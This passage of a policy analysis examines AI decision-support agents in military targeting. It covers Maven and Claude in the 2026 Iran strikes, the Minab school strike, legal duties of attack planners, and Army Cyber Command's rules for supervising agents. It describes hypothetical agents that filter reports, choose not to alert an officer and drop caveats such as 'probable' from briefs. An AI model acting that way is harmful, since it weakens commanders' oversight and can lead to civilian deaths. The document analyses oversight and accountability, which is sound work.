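| Claude inside Maven | Drafts and recommends | Supplier's documents and press reports |
| NATO's Maven | Drafts and recommends | NATO statements |
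| Agent Network | Recommends | Official announcement |
| Thunderforge | Drafts and recommends | Official and company announcements |
| Gospel and Lavender | Recommends, but close to deciding if reviews lasted seconds | Unnamed officers, whose account the army disputes |
| Delta | Shares information for people to act on | Researchers' accounts |

### A thousand targets in a day

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS estimated that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026).

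Officials have said openly that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds", and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Maven's use is well documented, but there is little documentation of how much it contributed to the tempo. Both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance.

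CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which the United States fought without Maven. These comparisons are hard to reconcile if both refer to targets, though they may measure different things. Available aircraft and missiles also limit how many targets a force can hit, whatever software it uses.

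Reports also differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while most accounts say that US forces struck that many. If both were exact, US forces might have struck every target the model suggested, which would be alarming. More likely, the same number is being used for both the targets suggested and the targets struck.

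The pace of targeting is also weak evidence of how long officers spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, and staffs prepare much of an opening attack long in advance. At the four minutes per target assumed earlier, nine officers each working an eight-hour shift could check all 1,000, and a large headquarters could assign that many. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command checked every target, or what a check involved.

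### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran said 168 children died. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of the cause rest mainly on leaks.

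According to early leaks reported by The New York Times (2026) on 11 March, investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and outdated targeting information may have caused the mistake. The school stood on what had been part of a military base. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people rather than AI.

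Later reports explained why the old data had survived. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

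Bloomberg's September investigation then attributed a larger role to AI, citing officials involved in the unpublished review who listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts. This summary of the investigation comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings it describes. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

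These accounts are compatible. People let a false record stand for years, the software put it forward, and other people approved it. That isn't clearly a case of automation bias, because a reviewer who saw the same old record that Maven used had no other information to check the recommendation against. Removing the AI might not have saved the school either, since NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, long before Maven existed. But if commanders relied on Maven to replace hours of analysts' work, they may also have lost the time when someone might have compared the old picture with a new one.

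It would help to know whether Claude had any part in the recommendation, whether Maven displayed the age of the record, and how long the reviewer spent on it. The system's logs might show all three.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which is thin sourcing for an important change. The idea is sensible, because software could compare every target's file with the latest satellite image and hold back any site that had gained a wall or a playground. This would require recent images and a person with the authority to stop the strike.

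### Accuracy and civilian harm

The available figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the models have probably improved since. Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure the machine's labels before human review, not the error rate of strikes. Recognising an object is also only part of the problem, since a model could correctly label the building in Minab as a building without detecting that it was full of children.

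Faster targeting can also lower the rate of mistakes while increasing their number. Suppose a force strikes 300 targets a day and 1% are wrong, or three a day. If better software lets it strike 1,000 a day and only 0.5% are wrong, it makes five mistakes a day. The military could correctly report that it had halved its error rate, even though it was making more mistakes.

One study, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked directly for an effect on civilians from the early use of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the US military introduced the technology, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed. But the finding counts against assuming that better data will protect civilians,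 as the Pentagon does when it promises that Agent Network will prioritise "the reduction of collateral risk".

Testing that promise would require a record of each recommendation, including rejected ones, showing what evidence the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what investigators later found at the site. It would also require records of similar strikes that staffs planned without the software, for comparison. Armed forces already hold most of this information, but damage assessments from the air can miss people under rubble, so investigators would also need reports from the ground.

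## Who holds authority and who answers for the outcome

Responsibility for an AI-assisted strike depends on law, doctrine and policy, so even a complete record of the strike would not be enough to establish who was responsible. These sources show what armed forces permit, but not what their staffs do in practice. The main American policy on autonomy in war concerns weapons and largely does not cover a staff agent that only makes recommendations.

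### A directive written for weapons

The policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the department's directives website still has the 2023 text. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

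Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it, with some exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles. The armed services must test the weapon against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator.

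A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This includes systems whose software finds possible targets and shows them to the operator. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, but they still need testing and must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A fires agent also finds possible targets and shows them to an officer, but the directive covers only weapon systems. Software that highlights a rocket battery in a gunner's sight therefore falls under the directive, while an agent that puts the same battery on the brigade's target list probably doesn't. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover an intelligence agent that redirects an unarmed drone. However, the department's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, so a lawyer could argue that targeting software wired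 directly to the guns belongs to the weapon.

Other rules still apply to a staff agent. The law of war covers an attack whatever software helped plan it, and the White House memorandum requires all national security AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. But these requirements are general and, unlike the directive, don't name who must give approval.

The directive doesn't require a human operator to always be in the loop. A commander can exercise the "appropriate" judgement before launching a weapon, and the senior review exists for weapons that then choose targets without an operator. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

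CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would include an orchestrator that sends armed drones to attack, but not a fires agent that only makes recommendations. The paper also says the directive would then apply to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much broader category that might include a supply agent that sends shells to a battery.

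Some members of Congress are scrutinising decision support directly. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations and who was responsible for dealing with civilian harm from such systems.

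Allies describe the human role in different terms. British doctrine, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO requires "clear human responsibility". A British and an American officer in the same headquarters could therefore work to different standards, and neither standard specifies what a person must have seen or understood before approving a target.

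### Judgement before the decision point

Davidovic argues that by the time a person approves a target, an agent may already have made the decisions that matter. Davidovic starts from the draft text governments are negotiating at the United Nations, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Governments disagree about what this means, so Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack happened. Someone's signature doesn't meet that minimum just because the attack would have been stopped without it.

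A force usually chooses a target mainly because of the mission's purpose and the data used to identify and assess it. Agents process both the purpose and the data when they combine data and manage the battle.

Davidovic then describes how agents take over initiative and interpretation. An agent with initiative decides whether it has enough evidence, whether to send another sensor and whether to call a person. An agent that interprets decides what conflicting reports mean, breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. Its memory of earlier events also affects how it reads new ones. Developers can write an explicit rule for when the agent must call a person, but a language model may still interpret that rule.

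An agent might receive a drone report of two long vehicles and an intercepted radio message, and decide that both concern the same rocket battery. Because similar vehicles turned out to be launchers the day before, it decides not to wake the intelligence officer. At 03:30 the fires officer sees one confirmed battery and approves the strike. The fires officer makes a real choice, but the agent's earlier choices explain most of why the strike happened.

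Davidovic concludes that nobody can justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage the battle in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Davidovic argues that human judgement during design and testing is not enough, because an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals takes the outcome too far from anything its developers or commander intended. Live supervision would not be enough either, because nobody could follow so many steps without another AI tool. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the target is a rocket battery.

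The best reply is that human staffs filter information too. A brigade commander does not see every drone report. The intelligence officer decides which reports belong together, which to leave out and when to wake the commander. In Davidovic's own analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor about the suspect's gun but leaves out the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The police officer's omission does explain the mistake, but few people would conclude that prosecutors must stop relying on the police. Generals who rely on their staffs still exercise judgement, so filtering alone does not remove human judgement from a decision.

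A commander depends on a partial picture whether a major or an AI agent filters the reports, and errors by either can be equally misleading. But a major who merges two reports has exercised judgement, and investigators can ask why. If an agent merges them, no person has made that judgement, and the explanation the model generates may not match what produced the output. A commander also learns over months what a particular major tends to miss, but what they learn about an agent may no longer apply if the supplier replaces its model overnight.

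One advantage of agents over a human staff is that they can log every report they set aside. If the fires officer can open those reports, and ordinary code blocks any strike on an unconfirmed target, the explanation again includes a good deal of human judgement. Davidovic similarly recommends control software with some parts that no language model interprets. The conclusion therefore seems too strong for an agent that summarises twenty reports the intelligence officer has also read, but it is much more convincing for one that combines thousands of reports nobody else will open.

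### Those who plan or decide on an attack

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, they must call off the attack. If they doubt whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, they must presume that the enemy isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

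In a command post, the word "plan" extends these duties beyond the commander to the people who prepare the attack. A headquarters can give an agent the fires planner's work but not the planner's legal duties. Those stay with the remaining people, who now have more to verify and fewer colleagues to help.

The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the commander's brief lists a "probable" rocket battery and a drone is free to look again, checking is feasible and firing without checking would be hard to defend. If an agent has dropped the word "probable" from the brief, the commander may honestly and reasonably believe that someone confirmed the battery. The commander may then have acted lawfully in firing, even though the headquarters had information that should have prevented the strike.

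Investigators would then have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the brief. That would depend on how well the unit had tested the agent, whether anyone knew that it left out caveats, and how long it would have taken to open the original report. Software can also raise the standard a staff is held to. If a staff has a tool that can compare a target's file with that morning's satellite image in seconds, it will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

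The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a formal role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It has not asked for a ban on decision-support systems, and accepts that better information could help commanders protect civilians. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), it says these systems should support human judgement rather than replace it, because the legal duties belong to people. That is hard to reconcile with a person reviewing the software's output for only a few seconds, even if the software is usually right.

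### Why an agent can't be second in command

US Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. They can delegate authority but not this responsibility. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS applied the same principle to AI, saying that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Criminal law is narrower. International courts can convict a commander for war crimes committed by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an agent that mistakes farm lorries for launchers has not done so. Prosecutors would have to find a person at fault, such as a commander who kept using a tool known to omit caveats. If everyone acted more or less reasonably, there may be no crime,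 although the commander could still lose their job and the state would be responsible for any breach of the law by its forces.

Developers may share the moral responsibility. Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions increasingly "drive outcomes" as systems become more autonomous. But developers have no authority over the brigade, so the commander is still responsible even if developers share that responsibility.

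Calling an agent a "deputy" would be misleading, because a deputy commander can accept risk. The Fort Polk captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, base their limits for agents on Army planning doctrine. They read that doctrine as also leaving the commander to frame the problem and define the desired end state. They think the commander's functions cannot be delegated to machines, but "not because of regulatory prohibition". If the limits appear only in unit procedures, each brigade will set its own until the Army sets limits for all of them.

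The White House memorandum comes closer to a general rule by defining the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority. The definition applies only to that memorandum, but software does not obviously fit it.

Suppose the brigade loses contact with its commander's vehicle at the river at 03:30. The unit's order or standing procedures name who takes over, perhaps a deputy commander or the executive officer. Until that person takes command, the battalions can keep acting on the commander's intent within the authority they already have. An agent can alert the successor, list what has changed since the last order and show which decisions are due.

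The agent can also carry out a decision the commander made in advance. For example, the commander may have ordered the lead battalion to go north if the southern bridge falls before 04:00. If it does, the agent can pass on that instruction. But if the northern bank has also flooded, nobody has decided what to do. The agent has to find a person with authority, even if it could make a good guess at what the commander would have wanted. If it can't reach anyone, the battalion commander on the bank has to decide.

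A brigade that replaced its human executive officer with an agent would lose a possible successor to the commander, and a comparison of planning times would not show that loss.

### Cyber Command's rules for its agents

At US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, personnel watch an agent perform routine tasks before a governance board decides, task by task, what it may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all work still had a human in the loop.

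Each agent has a work role that a person could also hold, such as data engineer or host analyst. It must pass the command's job qualification process before it gets a mission, and when it makes a mistake, personnel correct it and send it back for more training. Commanders review each mission's safeguards and decide which tasks to delegate. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said in August, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*.

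The arrangement is a sensible model for a brigade because it ties permission to a particular task and assigns someone to grant it. It also fills a gap left by Directive 3000.09, which excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. But it is unclear from the public accounts what record an agent needs before the board will let it work alone, or whether the board has ever refused.

"Human in the loop" may also mean less oversight here than the phrase suggests. Ceder reports that the teams of agents check in with their human teams daily. Eubank said that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent could do about three months of an officer's work between check-ins. Daily check-ins may be fine for sorting network logs, which somebody can redo, but they would be far too infrequent for a fires agent, whose mistakes can kill people within minutes.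 A brigade would need to set how often an agent checks in by how much harm it could do in between.

Supervising the agents also takes people. TechRadar reports that a task force of roughly ten handles their training and technical needs. A brigade is unlikely to have ten such specialists to spare, so it would probably have to accept the permissions a higher headquarters had given the agents after testing them in other conditions.

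### A supplier's limits on use

Suppliers as well as commanders can limit what an agent does, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. The Pentagon's January 2026 policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

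The government argues that commanders and elected officials, who answer for the use of force, should decide which lawful missions software performs. It also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A staff would be in serious trouble if it lost its planning agent during a river crossing because a company objected to the operation.

Anthropic argues that it sought two specific limits and that the government punished it for speaking up about them. A federal court in California agreed in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A more general argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and "any lawful use" includes many uses for which a model is too unreliable.

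On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

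Meanwhile, the White House memorandum had made the government's position general policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

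The memorandum groups a supplier's right to refuse certain uses in advance with the power to switch off a system during an operation. A contract could allow the first without the second. The Pentagon could then buy another model for the excluded uses, and a brigade would know before the battle what its agent would not do.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have stopped a staff agent from recommending targets. Claude was already doing language work inside Maven, where people formally approve the strikes, so the limit on fully autonomous weapons left much the same gap as Directive 3000.09. A supplier can also affect a staff's work without objecting to a mission. In MA-Bench, a provider's content filter cut off nine planning briefs mid-sentence. A contract clause against disabling a model might not cover a filter that was already in place when the government bought the model, so a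 unit would have to test for such limits.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China may also have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

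Leaders can put such a commitment in writing. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House's written account said that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement named the specific decision that people had to control, though it was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is much vaguer about each. "Involved" could describe a fires officer who opens the original drone report, one who approves sixty recommendations an hour without reading most of them, or a commander who sets conditions the day before and is asleep during the attack. Neither government could easily check what the other's officers do, because a log with a name beside every strike would look the same in all three cases.
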